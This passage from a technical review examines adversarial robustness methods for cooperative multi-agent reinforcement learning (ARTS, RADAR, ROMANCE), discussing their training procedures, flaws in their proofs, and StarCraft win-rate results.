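3. Update a central estimate Q̂(s, a) of the protagonists' return, where a includes the actions of both sides. The target is r + γQ̂(s′, a′), and a′ is what the current protagonists and antagonists would do next.
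4. Update the protagonists that played, using Q̂, and the antagonists that played, using −Q̂. Policies that sat out the episode stay as they are.

Unlike the target in Q-learning, the target in the third step does not take a maximum over actions, because some of the agents are trying to make the value small. Q̂ therefore estimates how well the protagonists do against the antagonists as both sides currently play. Phan and colleagues use this shared estimate to coordinate the training of the two sides.

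They also designed a version for the extreme case of one protagonist and N − 1 antagonists. The classical algorithm for this kind of game, Minimax-Q, looks for the action that does best against the opponents' worst reply. Seven antagonists with six actions each have 279,936 possible joint replies. Phan and colleagues' shortcut, *QMixMax*, trains the antagonists with QMIX, so the worst joint reply is simply each antagonist's own favourite action. Finding it takes 42 values. The protagonist then learns from

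max over aᵢ of Q̂(s, ⟨aᵢ, a₋ᵢ⟩), where a₋ᵢ = argmax Q̂_ant

### The factory experiment

Phan and colleagues tested ARTS on a simulated factory, a 5 × 5 grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent must take four random tasks to the right types of machine and then leave by the exit. The team earns 1 for each finished task and 1 for each agent that leaves with all its tasks done, and loses 0.1 per step for every agent that has not finished. Agents see each other's positions but not each other's tasks. Two agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so an agent standing in the wrong place blocks the others.

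Phan and colleagues trained teams of four and eight agents at antagonist ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, and they repeated every setting 50 times. The agents learned with QMIX or with independent deep Q-networks (DQN), where each agent learns by itself. They measured the *completion rate*, the share of protagonists that finished all their tasks. Because each team had learned alongside its own antagonists, they drew protagonists and antagonists at random from different training runs and tested each pairing for 100 episodes.

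The QMIX teams kept a completion rate above 0.5 as long as antagonists made up no more than half the team, even when the teams had never met an antagonist in training. When three quarters or more of the agents were hostile, no QMIX or DQN team trained without antagonists got above 0.5, while the teams trained at an antagonist ratio of 0.75 coped well. In the eight-agent factory, DQN teams trained at that ratio stayed above 0.6 with half or more of the agents hostile. Training with antagonists therefore helped most clearly when most of the agents were hostile, which is a rather extreme case.

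However, in the eight-agent factory, the teams trained at 0.75 completed less when their new partners were ordinary cooperative agents. Phan and colleagues suggest that these protagonists behave conservatively because they cannot tell cooperative agents from antagonists. The antagonists learned to approach protagonists and block their paths, so the protagonists learned to keep away from all other agents. In his dissertation, *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Phan calls this a trade-off between resilience and best-case performance.

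### Reusing the antagonists as a test suite

After training, the antagonists can also test other teams. An engineer freezes all the policies, replaces randomly chosen team members with antagonists, and counts how often the remaining members fail. The proportion of members replaced sets the difficulty. The engineer does not need to know how the team works inside or train a new attacker for each version of the software. Phan and colleagues stress that the procedure cannot verify a team, because one that passes may still have flaws the antagonists did not find.

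The score for each set of antagonists was its *flaw probability*, which is 1 minus the completion rate, averaged over teams from several training methods. QMixMax's antagonists scored highest in the four-agent factory (0.67), and those from DQN at a ratio of 0.75 scored highest in the eight-agent factory (0.71). Agents acting at random scored lowest in both factories and exceeded 0.5 only with eight agents.

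The comparison with random agents favors the learned antagonists. The random agents replaced half of each team, while the antagonists in this comparison replaced three quarters or more, so part of the difference may come from the number of agents replaced. The learned antagonists are easier to compare with each other in the four-agent factory, where they all replaced three agents. There, QMixMax, Minimax-Q and DQN all scored above 0.6, while QMIX did not. The averages also include some teams that did badly against everyone, which raises every score.

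QMixMax is an odd case because its protagonists performed poorly in every test. A training method can evidently produce good attackers without producing a good team. When a lone protagonist faces seven saboteurs, it learns little, though the saboteurs still learn to sabotage.

### Varying the number of antagonists

ARTS users must choose the antagonist ratio before training, but the right ratio depends on how many agents will fail, which nobody knows in advance. With too many antagonists, the task is too hard for the protagonists to learn anything useful. With a fixed number, the team may cope badly with any other number. Phan, Belzner and colleagues therefore made the ratio random in their next system, *Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios* (RADAR), which they presented in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (2021).

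RADAR trains in phases of ten episodes. At the start of each phase it draws R_ant uniformly from [0, 1), and for each episode it randomly selects which agents will be antagonists. It updates the protagonists after odd-numbered phases and the antagonists after even-numbered ones, which makes it a form of alternating training with very short turns. The experiments ran for 4,000 phases, or 40,000 episodes.

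The formulas round the number of antagonists up, to ⌈R_ant · N⌉, and the number of protagonists down. A team of four is therefore equally likely to have one, two, three or four antagonists, so a quarter of its phases have no protagonist. With sixteen agents, only one phase in sixteen has none. An episode without antagonists almost never occurs, because R_ant would have to be exactly 0. The released code may handle these cases differently, but if it follows the formulas, small teams waste a good deal of training and almost never practise ordinary cooperation among all members.

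Other studies suggest that the number of hostile agents matters. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,000 experiments on four environments, including traffic control and power grids. They found that defences against disturbances to a whole group may fail when an attacker targets one agent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) reports that a single free-rider did more harm than a group, because free-riders in a group leave less for one another to take.

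### Two sums for two sides

A varying number of agents causes a technical problem. Most methods with centralised training, QMIX among them, use a network with a fixed number of inputs, so they expect a fixed number of agents. RADAR uses VDN instead, because a sum can have any number of terms. It keeps one sum of individual values for each side:

Σ_{i in D_pro} Q̂ᵢ,pro(τᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ (|D_pro| / N) · G_pro ]

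Σ_{j in D_ant} Q̂ⱼ,ant(τⱼ, aⱼ) = E[ −(|D_pro| / N) · G_pro ]

D_pro and D_ant are the sets of protagonists and antagonists in the episode, |D_pro| is the number of protagonists, and G_pro is their return. The right-hand sides are exact opposites, so they would cancel out if RADAR put all the agents into one sum. A network that always output 0 would then fit perfectly but be useless.

Dividing the first equation by |D_pro| gives an average protagonist value of G_pro / N, however many protagonists there are. Phan and colleagues include the factor |D_pro| / N because returns are on a larger scale when there are few antagonists, and those episodes could otherwise dominate the learning. It's hard to see how the factor prevents this. Suppose three protagonists in a team of four earn 6 in one episode, and a lone protagonist earns 2 in another. The targets become 4.5 and 0.5, so the first is nine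 times the second instead of three times. Phan's dissertation repeats the formula unchanged. RADAR may still work well, since the factor changes only the scale of the targets, not which actions look better within an episode.

### What RADAR's experiments found

The 2021 experiments used two domains, each in a small and a large version:

- In *predator-prey*, four predators hunt two prey on a 7 × 7 grid, or eight hunt four on a 10 × 10 grid. A capture needs one predator on the prey's square and another within its sight. The score is the number of captures per protagonist.
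- The *factory* is the ARTS domain with four or sixteen agents, a view limited to 5 × 5 squares and a smaller penalty for delay. The score is again the completion rate.

Phan and colleagues compared RADAR with four actor-critic methods, which use a learned value estimate to train a separate policy. In IAC, each agent learns independently. COMA evaluates an agent's action by comparing it with the other actions the agent could have taken. AC-QMIX uses QMIX's value estimate. Only M3DDPG uses adversarial training, and it trains each agent as if *all* the other agents were trying to hurt it.

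Before training any of these, they prepared 40 groups of test agents. Ten were cooperative and took over half of the team. The other thirty were hostile, ten each at ratios of ¼, ½ and ¾. After every ten episodes of training, each team played 50 episodes with every group. Its *worst-case performance* was its lowest average score over the 40 groups, and its *cooperation performance* was its average score with the ten cooperative groups. The table shows how the methods compared, over 20 training runs each:

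| Domain | Cooperation performance | Worst-case performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 agents | COMA, AC-QMIX and IAC slightly ahead of RADAR | the same three competitive with RADAR |
| Predator-prey, 8 agents | the same three slightly ahead | RADAR clearly best |
| Factory, 4 agents | the same three slightly ahead | RADAR clearly best |
| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR best | RADAR clearly best |

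M3DDPG came last in every comparison. The methods without antagonists had especially poor worst-case results in the sixteen-agent factory. A larger team has more agents available to make up for a failure, but this only makes it more robust if they have learned to fill in for each other.

Phan and colleagues also trained versions of RADAR with a fixed ratio. On average, training without antagonists beat a ratio of ½ in the four-agent factory but did worse than it in the sixteen-agent factory, although the tasks were of the same kind. RADAR with the random ratio came first or second in both. So the random ratio does not always beat the best fixed one, but it removes the need to search for that ratio. Replacing the two sums with independent learning gave worse results than RADAR, which suggests that shared credit within each side matters too.

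"Worst case" here means the worst of 40 ready-made groups. Fixed-ratio versions of RADAR produced all the hostile groups, so the test attackers came from the same family as RADAR's training attackers, which may favour RADAR over the baselines. Phan and colleagues argue that a shared suite is fairer and needs less computation than training a new adversary for every method, and it does give every method the same opponents. But none of the test attackers trained against the finished team, so the suite can miss a weakness that a fresh attacker, like those Dong and colleagues used, would find.

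Li and colleagues would also object to the word "resilient" in RADAR's name. They use *resilience* for recovery after a disturbance has ended and *robustness* for performance while it lasts. RADAR's antagonists stay until the end of the episode, so its tests measure robustness.

### A limit on how many, not how often

The antagonist ratio works like an attack budget that limits the number of hostile agents rather than hostile actions. One antagonist in the four-agent factory can sabotage the team at all 50 steps, whereas the attackers of Yuan and colleagues could force at most eight actions per battle. A protagonist in RADAR therefore learns to manage without the hostile agent or avoid it, but gets no practice in cooperating again with a teammate that recovers after a two-step fault. Phan and colleagues did not test faults that end partway through an episode.

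The ratio does allow several agents to fail at once. Lee and colleagues cite RADAR among methods that often target a single agent per attack, but RADAR's antagonists can make up most of the team. A related test is to remove teammates. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train against attacks that cut groups of agents off from each other, and report better results than earlier robust methods when some agents are absent.

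ARTS and RADAR draw the attackers' victims at random instead of letting the attackers choose them, which removes one cause of cycling. In the guarding game, a random draw would pick each member half the time, and the team would spread out. The draw by itself therefore varies which agents are attacked and, in RADAR, how many.

Each agent has its own antagonist network but, as in RAP, nothing in the reward makes the antagonists behave differently from one another. If blocking the factory's entry works, every antagonist can learn to do it. The ten test groups at each ratio came from separate training runs, so they may well have been more varied than the antagonists that any one team trained against.

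Both papers report the same kind of instability. In ARTS, QMixMax and Minimax-Q improved slightly faster than the other methods for the first 1,000 episodes, then got much worse after 3,000. RADAR with a single protagonist also rose fastest and then declined, which Phan and colleagues attribute to the antagonists eventually learning to stall that protagonist. One side became too strong, and the score fell without recovering, so this doesn't look like cycling.

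Cycling would be hard to spot in the ARTS training curves, since a team could keep a steady completion rate against the current antagonists after forgetting how to handle earlier ones. ARTS has some protection because its buffer holds the last 20,000 steps, about 400 full episodes, so the protagonists keep learning from encounters with slightly older antagonists. Cycling would be easier to detect with RADAR's fixed test groups, because a team that kept returning to old strategies should show repeated drops against the same 40 opponents. The only decline Phan and colleagues discuss is in the single-protagonist version.

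## ROMANCE: how its attackers are limited, trained and kept diverse

RADAR's antagonists could sabotage a team at every step, and nothing in their reward made them behave differently from one another. ROMANCE (Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers), introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, limits each attacker to a fixed number of attacks per battle and adds a training term that pushes it to behave differently from the other attackers. The team then trains against attackers drawn from an archive of past ones. It learns with QMIX or a similar method, and as usual, training alternates between the team and its attackers.

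### A budget of forced actions

Yuan and colleagues call their model a *limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP*. It is the Dec-POMDP from the start of this report with one more element, the attack budget K:

⟨N, S, A, P, K, Ω, O, R, γ⟩

The attacker is a policy π_adv(â | s, a, k). It receives the full state s, the joint action a that the agents have just chosen and the number k of attacks it has left, and it returns the joint action â that the game actually carries out. The next state then comes from P(s′ | s, â) and the reward is R(s, â, s′), so the agents' own choice a matters only if the attacker lets it stand. Over a whole episode the attacker must respect

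Σₜ Σᵢ I(âₜⁱ ≠ aₜⁱ) ≤ K

where I(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sum adds one for every agent whose action changes, at every step. Changing the actions of three agents at the same moment therefore costs three attacks.

Yuan and colleagues set the attack budget K by hand for each map, from 4 on 3m to 8 on 2s3z, 3s_vs_3z and MMM. They leave an automatic search for the best budget to future work.

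Lee and colleagues adopt this model for their 2025 method but use the same letter for a different count. They subtract one from the budget for each step at which the attacker changes anything, however many agents it hits. Both ways of counting give the same result for ROMANCE, whose attackers never hit more than one agent at a time. A budget of 8 allows far more interference in Lee and colleagues' experiments, because an attacker can hit several agents in one step.

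ROMANCE's definition and pseudocode also differ slightly in how they count attacks. Under the definition, an attack that leaves the victim's action unchanged doesn't count toward the attacker's limit. In Yuan and colleagues' pseudocode, the attacker uses up one attack whenever it selects a victim, even if the forced action is the one the victim had already chosen. For example, a dead unit in SMAC can only do nothing, so targeting one wastes an attack. This makes little difference to a trained attacker, which can learn to avoid dead units.

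### Whom to attack, and what to make it do

An attacker with complete freedom would have a great many options. On 2s3z each of the five agents has 11 actions, which makes 161,051 joint actions. ROMANCE cuts this down by splitting the attacker into two parts:

π_adv(â | s, a, k) = v(i | s, k) · g(â | i, a, k)

The function v picks the victim i, or picks "null", which means that nobody is attacked at this step. The function g then decides what the victim does. If v picks null or the budget is gone, g leaves a as it is. Only v learns. For g, Yuan and colleagues use a fixed rule from earlier work on attacking single agents, which forces the victim to take the action with the lowest value by its own estimate:

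âᵢ = argmin over aᵢ of Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ)

On 2s3z, v has six options at each step, one for each of the five agents and one for waiting. If a Stalker's value estimates are 5 for shooting, 3 for stopping and 1 for walking into the Zealots, an attack makes it walk into the Zealots. The attacker's skill is in choosing which unit to attack and when.

Lee and colleagues say their own rule differs because it picks the action that minimises the joint value Q_tot instead of the victim's individual value Qᵢ. With QMIX or VDN, both rules pick the same action, apart from ties, because Q_tot never falls when an individual value rises. The action with the lowest Qᵢ therefore also gives the lowest Q_tot, as long as the other agents' actions stay the same.

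The rule takes little compute, but it considers only one forced action at a time, because Qᵢ estimates what happens if the agent takes an action now and the team then carries on as usual. Suppose that one forced step away from the group does little harm, but five in a row take a Marauder out of the battle. If some other action does slightly more harm on its own, the rule will choose that action every time and never force the five steps. The rule also relies on the team's estimates for actions that a good team rarely takes, which are based on the least experience. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a hand-made rule of this kind, and suggest attacking the agents' observations as one alternative.

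### Choosing victims is an ordinary decision problem

Once the team is frozen and g is fixed, v is the only thing left that can change. Yuan and colleagues prove that finding the best v is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard problem of a single agent that sees the full state. Its parts are:

- The state is the pair (s, k), the situation in the battle together with the number of attacks left.
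- The action is one of the n agents, or null.
- The reward is −R(s, â, s′), the negative of what the team earns.
- The next situation s′ follows P(s′ | s, â). The number k falls by 1 if â differs from a and otherwise stays the same, and every battle starts with k = K.

The remaining budget has to be part of the state because it changes what the attacker should do. With eight attacks left, the attacker may do well to disturb a Stalker as the two sides close in, but with one left it might do better to wait until the Stalker is about to make a kill.

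The attacker's expected return in the MDP is the negative of the team's expected return under attack, which is proved by induction on the budget k. When k = 0, the attacker can do nothing, so the team gets its ordinary return and the attacker gets the negative of it. For larger k, the equations for the two values match term by term with opposite signs, so the result holds for every budget up to K. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train v.

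"Best" here means best among attackers that use the rule g. An attacker free to force other actions might do more damage, and the theorem does not bound how much more.

A more awkward problem is that the proof treats the agents as having no memory. It writes the team's joint action as π(s), with each agent responding only to its current observation. In the experiments, each agent's network contains a recurrent layer that summarises its history τᵢ, and the forced action also depends on τᵢ. The same battle position with the same budget can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what the agents saw earlier, so (s, k) is not enough to predict what happens next. The theorem holds if the agents' histories are added to the state, because (s, τ, k) does determine the probabilities. But the attacker's network, which has a single hidden layer of 64 units, receives only s and k. Part of the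 state is hidden from it, so the theorem does not guarantee that this attacker is optimal.

### Making an attacker save its attacks

A limited budget makes an attacker harder to train, because one that starts by acting at random uses up the budget almost at once. On 2s3z, if it picks evenly among its six options, it attacks on five steps out of six, so its eight attacks last fewer than ten steps on average. It then gets almost no experience of attacking in the middle of a battle, when an attack might be worth most.

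Pang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization*, study this problem in general, for tasks in which an agent can take some action only a few times per episode. Their example is a fighter pilot with a handful of missiles, which ordinary random exploration fires before the opponent is in range. They penalize the agent for departing from a reference distribution in which the limited action is rare.

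Yuan and colleagues take over this objective for their attackers:

max_v E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R̄ₜ − λ D_KL(v(· | s̄ₜ), p_ref) ) ]

Here s̄ is the pair (s, k) and R̄ is the attacker's reward, −R. The reference p_ref gives probability 1 − δ to waiting and splits the small remainder δ evenly among attacks on the n agents. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of v · ln(v / p_ref). It is zero when v equals the reference and grows as v puts more weight on options that are rare under the reference. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

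Pang and colleagues estimate the reference distribution while the agent learns. They withhold one action at a time, check whether the agent scores better, and give a low probability to actions that are best used rarely. ROMANCE doesn't need this step because the scarce actions are known in advance, so Yuan and colleagues fix δ at 0.05.

The best policy under this objective has a closed form. At a single state, v has to maximise Σ v(ā)Q̄(ā) − λ Σ v(ā) ln(v(ā)/p_ref(ā)), with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Q̄(ā) − λ ln(v(ā)/p_ref(ā)) must be the same for every option ā, which gives

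v(ā | s̄) = p_ref(ā) · exp(Q̄(s̄, ā)/λ) / Z(s̄)

where Z(s̄) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each option starts with its reference probability and gains weight exponentially with its value.

Take the experiments' settings, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.04, with a team of five. The reference probability of attacking any one agent is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and that of waiting is 0.95, which is 95 times as much. For an attack on a given agent to be as likely as waiting, the exponential has to make up this factor of 95:

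exp((Q̄_attack − Q̄_wait)/0.04) = 95, so Q̄_attack − Q̄_wait = 0.04 · ln 95 ≈ 0.18

The next table shows how sharply the choice changes around that point, if attacking any of the other four agents is worth exactly as much as waiting:

| Extra value of attacking this agent | Probability of attacking it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.18 | 49% |
| 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 95% |

On the usual SMAC scale, where a perfect battle earns about 20, a value of 0.18 is less than 1% of the return. So the attacker passes up attacks that would barely reduce the team's return and makes nearly every attack that would reduce it by noticeably more than 0.18. The threshold rises slowly with team size because δ is spread over more agents. It is about 0.16 for the three Marines on 3m and 0.21 for the ten units on MMM. If all five agents on 2s3z are equally good targets, a value of 0.12 is enough to make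 some attack as likely as waiting, since attacks on the five agents have a combined reference probability of 0.05.

The attacker learns Q̄ in much the same way as in Q-learning, but with a softened maximum in the target:

y = r̄ + γλ ln( Σ p_ref(ā′) exp(Q̄(s̄′, ā′)/λ) )

In the last row of the table, ordinary Q-learning would value the state at 0.30, the value of its best option, while the softened maximum gives 0.12. The difference of 0.18 is the penalty for attacking, so the attacker also accounts for this penalty when it plans later steps.

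The penalty of 0.18 per attack helps an attacker that is still learning to avoid wasting attacks. An attacker that could compute its best policy exactly would not need it, because the value of each state already depends on k, and an early attack leaves fewer for later. The penalty has a small drawback. Attacks left over at the end of a battle are worth nothing, so without the penalty the best policy would always use the whole budget, but with it the attacker may leave some attacks unused.

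### Pushing the attackers apart

Even a well-trained single attacker can overfit to one version of the team, as Yuan and colleagues note, so ROMANCE trains four at a time. RAP trained several attackers too and relied on random starting weights to make them differ. ROMANCE rewards the difference directly, with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* of the attackers' choices:

JSD(v₁, …, vₘ) = (1/m) Σⱼ D_KL(vⱼ, v̄)

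where v̄ is the average of the m attackers' probabilities at the same state. The divergence is 0 if all the attackers make the same choice. Suppose that, at some moment on 2s3z, each of four attackers has settled on one option. If three would attack the same Stalker and the fourth would attack a Zealot, the divergence is 0.56. If two would attack the Stalker and two the Zealot, it is 0.69, and if all four have different plans it reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Waiting counts as a plan, so an attacker that strikes now differs from one that holds back for later.

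ROMANCE averages this quantity over the *attack points*, the states at which at least one of the attackers had budget left and chose to attack. The attackers then minimise

L_adv = (average error of the attackers' value estimates) − α · (average divergence at the attack points)

The first term is the usual squared difference between Q̄ and its target y, and α sets how much diversity counts.

The probabilities vⱼ are computed from the value estimates Q̄ⱼ, so attackers can behave differently only if their estimates differ. The diversity term therefore rewards attackers for inaccurate estimates, and because λ is so small, a small error is enough. If an attacker raises its estimate for one agent by 0.18 without good reason, the squared error is about 0.03, but the chance that it attacks that agent rises from 1% to 49%. Its divergence from an otherwise identical attacker rises from 0 to about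 0.19. With a large α, attackers will drift towards different victims whether or not those victims are worth attacking. With α = 0, only the random starting points and the archive keep the attackers different.

All attackers share the rule g, so they can differ in whom they attack and when, but not in what they make a victim do. The divergence also compares attackers in states that only one of them reached. Suppose one attacker's early attacks lead to a battle in which the whole team has retreated, and a second attacker never brings this about. The second attacker's choices in that battle still count towards the divergence, although it will never have to make them. The divergence can therefore overstate how differently the two attackers behave in play.

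### The archive

The diversity term only compares attackers that are training at the same time. If all four switch to new attacks, the team may forget how to handle the old ones. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues add an archive, an idea they take from *quality-diversity* algorithms. These are evolutionary methods that collect many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of searching for the single best one.

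The archive needs a measure of each half of that name. An attacker's quality is its expected return against the current team:

Quality(i) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄ₜ | π ]

As R̄ is the negative of the team's reward, the attacker with the highest quality is the one that leaves the team with the least. The distance between two attackers is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their choices, averaged over the attack points of either:

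Dist(i, j) = E[ JSD(vᵢ(· | s̄), vⱼ(· | s̄)) ]

In the main experiments the archive holds at most 15 attackers, and three rules govern it:

- *Selection.* ROMANCE draws the four attackers for the next round from the archive, and favours those with higher quality.
- *Admission.* After training, it compares each of the four with the most similar attacker in the archive. If their distance reaches a threshold, the new attacker goes in. If they are closer than that, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random.
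- *Deletion.* When the archive exceeds its capacity, the oldest attacker goes.

ROMANCE uses an attacker's quality only for selection. When two attackers are too similar, it keeps one at random, so the weaker one survives half of the time. Deletion depends only on age, so a strong old attacker can be removed to make room for a mediocre new one that is sufficiently different.

ROMANCE trains attackers where an evolutionary algorithm would mutate them. Each round of training produces a changed copy of an attacker. Whether the archive gains a member depends on how much the copy differs from its parent. After a short round, the two may still be so similar that only one stays in the archive.

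### One generation, step by step

Yuan and colleagues call one pass through the algorithm a generation, and they run 800 of them. On 2s3z with a budget of 8, their pseudocode amounts to this:

1. Select four attackers from the archive according to their quality.
2. Freeze the team and let each of the four attackers play against it. The counter k starts at 8. At every step the agents choose their actions, and the attacker draws a victim or null from v. If it draws a victim while k is above zero, the victim takes its lowest-valued action and k falls by 1. The attacker's log records the state, its choice and the negative of the team's reward.
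3. Update the four attackers together, using both their value errors and the diversity term. Repeat the battles and the updates a set number of times.
4. Freeze the attackers and let each of them play again. This time the team learns from the battles, with QMIX's usual update. Repeat this a set number of times too.
5. Offer the four trained attackers to the archive under the admission and deletion rules.

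The first of these steps, selection from the archive, guards against forgetting. In RARL the team always trains against the latest version of its single attacker, and in RAP against the latest version of every attacker. In ROMANCE an attacker from several generations ago can be selected again. If the team can no longer handle that attacker, the attacker's quality is high again, and it should be among the first to return.

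That protection works only if the quality scores are up to date, because an old attacker's score measures how it did against the team at that time. Refreshing the scores requires all 15 attackers to play against the current team, and the pseudocode shows no separate step for that. The archive can also lose attackers quickly. If every trained attacker passes the distance test, four new ones enter in each generation, and the oldest-first rule removes an attacker within four generations. If the team gradually forgets how to handle an attack over fifty generations, the attacker that used it may be long gone by then. Attackers survive for much longer when most newcomers resemble one already in the archive and lose the coin toss.

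In the fourth step, the team's log records the action each agent chose, even when the attacker forced a different one, so the forced action's bad result is recorded against an action the victim never took. Setting aside effects on the attacker's remaining budget, the victim still prefers the right action, because the attacker picks its victim without looking at the chosen action, which makes all of that agent's actions equally likely to be overridden. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 5, 3 and 1, and an attacker forces the worst of them 20% of the time. The first action now appears to be worth 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 1 = 4.2, the second 2.6, and the worst still 1, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. The victim's teammates also learn what to do in the situations that forced actions lead to.

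### Testing the theorems about the team

Assuming that the attacker is deterministic, Yuan and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed attacker has an ordinary Dec-POMDP to solve. Its states are the pairs (s, k), where k is the number of attacks left, and its transitions and rewards follow from the forced joint action â. The agents' observations are unchanged, so no agent can see k. The printed transition formula mistakenly gives the probability P(s′ | s, â) both to keeping the budget and to losing one attack, so the probabilities add up to 2. The proof uses the correct rule, where k falls only if â differs from a, and the result holds.

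ROMANCE's attackers, however, draw their victims at random from v. For random attackers, Yuan and colleagues offer a weaker theorem, but its proof fails. They claim that some Dec-POMDP exists in which every joint policy has a value no higher than its true value under attack. A team that does well in that Dec-POMDP would then do at least as well against the attacker.

To build the new Dec-POMDP, Yuan and colleagues average the attacker's random choices out of the transitions and out of the rewards separately, and then multiply the two averages. In the real game, each forced action comes with its own transition and its own reward, so the correct quantity is the average of the products. They bridge the gap with what they call a basic property of expectation:

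E[f(X) g(X)] ≥ E[f(X)] · E[g(X)]

This holds when f and g tend to be high together, but fails when one is high where the other is low. For example, let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let f(X) = X and g(X) = 1 − X. One of the two factors is always zero, so E[fg] = 0, but E[f] and E[g] are both ½, so their product is ¼.

The same thing can happen in a game. Say that an episode lasts one step and the attacker always attacks, forcing action b or action c with equal probability. The game can end in state s₁ or s₂:

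| Forced action | Chance of ending in s₁ | Reward in s₁ | Chance of ending in s₂ | Reward in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Whichever action the attacker forces, the team earns a reward only one time in ten, so its true value is 0.1. The constructed game averages the end-state probabilities and the rewards separately. Each end state has probability 0.5 and an average reward of 0.5, so the constructed game is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5. This is five times the true value, although it is supposed to be a lower bound.

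The construction also wrongly weights the rewards on attacked steps, using probabilities that add up to the chance of an attack instead of 1. If the attacker strikes 5% of the time, the constructed game counts only 5% of the reward on the steps it attacks. This understates the team's performance when rewards are positive, which is the safer error, but would overstate it if rewards were negative.

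SMAC avoids both problems. Its reward is never negative and depends almost entirely on what happens to the enemy between one state and the next, so the action the attacker forced hardly matters once s and s′ are known. The lower bound should therefore hold on the maps that Yuan and colleagues used, though it is looser than it needs to be.

It is easy to do better. Instead of multiplying averages, let the new game's reward be the expected reward of a step, and let its transitions be the actual probabilities of what follows:

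R̃((s, k), a) = Σ_â π_adv(â | s, a, k) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, â) R(s, â, s′)

P̃((s′, k′) | (s, k), a) = Σ_â π_adv(â | s, a, k) P(s′ | s, â) I(k′ = k − I(â ≠ a))

In the example, R̃ is 0.1, which is the true value. In general, putting these two definitions into the equation for the value of a joint policy gives exactly the equation that Yuan and colleagues derive for the original game under attack. Since γ is below 1, that equation has a single solution, so the two values are equal for every joint policy. Averaging over the attacker's choices therefore repairs the theorem and strengthens it, replacing the lower bound that Yuan and colleagues claimed with an equality. The equality also holds for agents with memory, as long as the attacker's behaviour depends only on s, a and k, because the agents' experiences have the same probabilities in both games.

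The faulty construction is part of ROMANCE's justification and does not affect its training. The team learns from sampled battles, in which each forced action comes with its own reward and next state. Over many samples these average out to R̃ and P̃, and the algorithm never multiplies two separate averages.

Yuan and colleagues remark that the result extends easily to a population. The same argument does apply, provided that the state also includes the attacker's identity as a hidden variable. This is necessary because ROMANCE's team faces one attacker for a whole battle. Averaging the four attackers into a single random one that chose afresh at each step would produce a different game, just as RAP's steady winds differ from random gusts.

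A harder problem is that the attacker isn't fixed while the team trains, even within a single generation. In step 4 ROMANCE freezes v, the choice of victim, but the forced action is the one with the lowest Qᵢ, and Qᵢ belongs to the team, which is still learning. The pseudocode doesn't mention a frozen copy, so the attack changes whenever an update changes which of an agent's actions has the lowest Qᵢ. The shift is probably small over a few updates, and computing g from a copy of the team saved at the start of the step would remove it. Without that change, the theorems describe a slightly simpler procedure than the one that runs.

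Lee and colleagues cite these results as a guarantee that learning converges to the best policy, and they rely on that guarantee for their own attacker. Yuan and colleagues prove only that the team's problem is a Dec-POMDP when it faces one fixed attacker. QMIX does not reliably solve every Dec-POMDP, because it cannot represent all joint value functions, so the proof does not guarantee that it will solve this one. The proof also does not cover attackers that change from one generation to the next, so only the experiments can address whether the alternation settles down or cycles.

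## ROMANCE: what the StarCraft experiments show

Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six SMAC maps. They trained every method five times per map with different random seeds, and ran ROMANCE for 800 generations. Scores are average win rates, and margins marked ± are 95% confidence intervals.

The StarCraft experiments compared ROMANCE with four other teams, all built on QMIX: plain QMIX, RARL, RAP, and a random-attack team that trained under attacks on randomly chosen agents.

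Yuan and colleagues adapted RARL and RAP to teams. In their pseudocode, both methods use the same kind of attacker as ROMANCE, with the same budget, rule for forced actions and penalty for attacking. RARL has one such attacker, while RAP has a population of them and lacks only ROMANCE's diversity term and archive. The gap between RAP and ROMANCE therefore measures the combined effect of those two additions.

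RARL's scores are harder to interpret. In the pseudocode, the team plays one battle against each current attacker before each update, so a ROMANCE team learns from four battles per update and a RARL team learns from one. Unless Yuan and colleagues gave RARL more updates, its team trained on only a quarter as many battles over the 800 generations.

Yuan and colleagues then tested every finished team in ordinary battles, in battles with random attacks, and in battles against learned attackers that it had never met. They call these held-out attackers *EGA*, for evolutionary generation of attackers, because ROMANCE's own attacker-training procedure produced them in separate runs. They don't specify which teams the EGA attackers had learned to beat. The code released by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) includes a script that evolves attackers against an already trained team. If they used it with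 plain QMIX teams, that would partly explain why plain QMIX did worst against EGA.

### Win rates against the held-out attackers

The table gives the percentage of battles won against EGA attackers, with each map's attack budget K in brackets:

| Map | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (8) | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m (4) | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
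| 3s_vs_3z (8) | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
| 8m (5) | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM (8) | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
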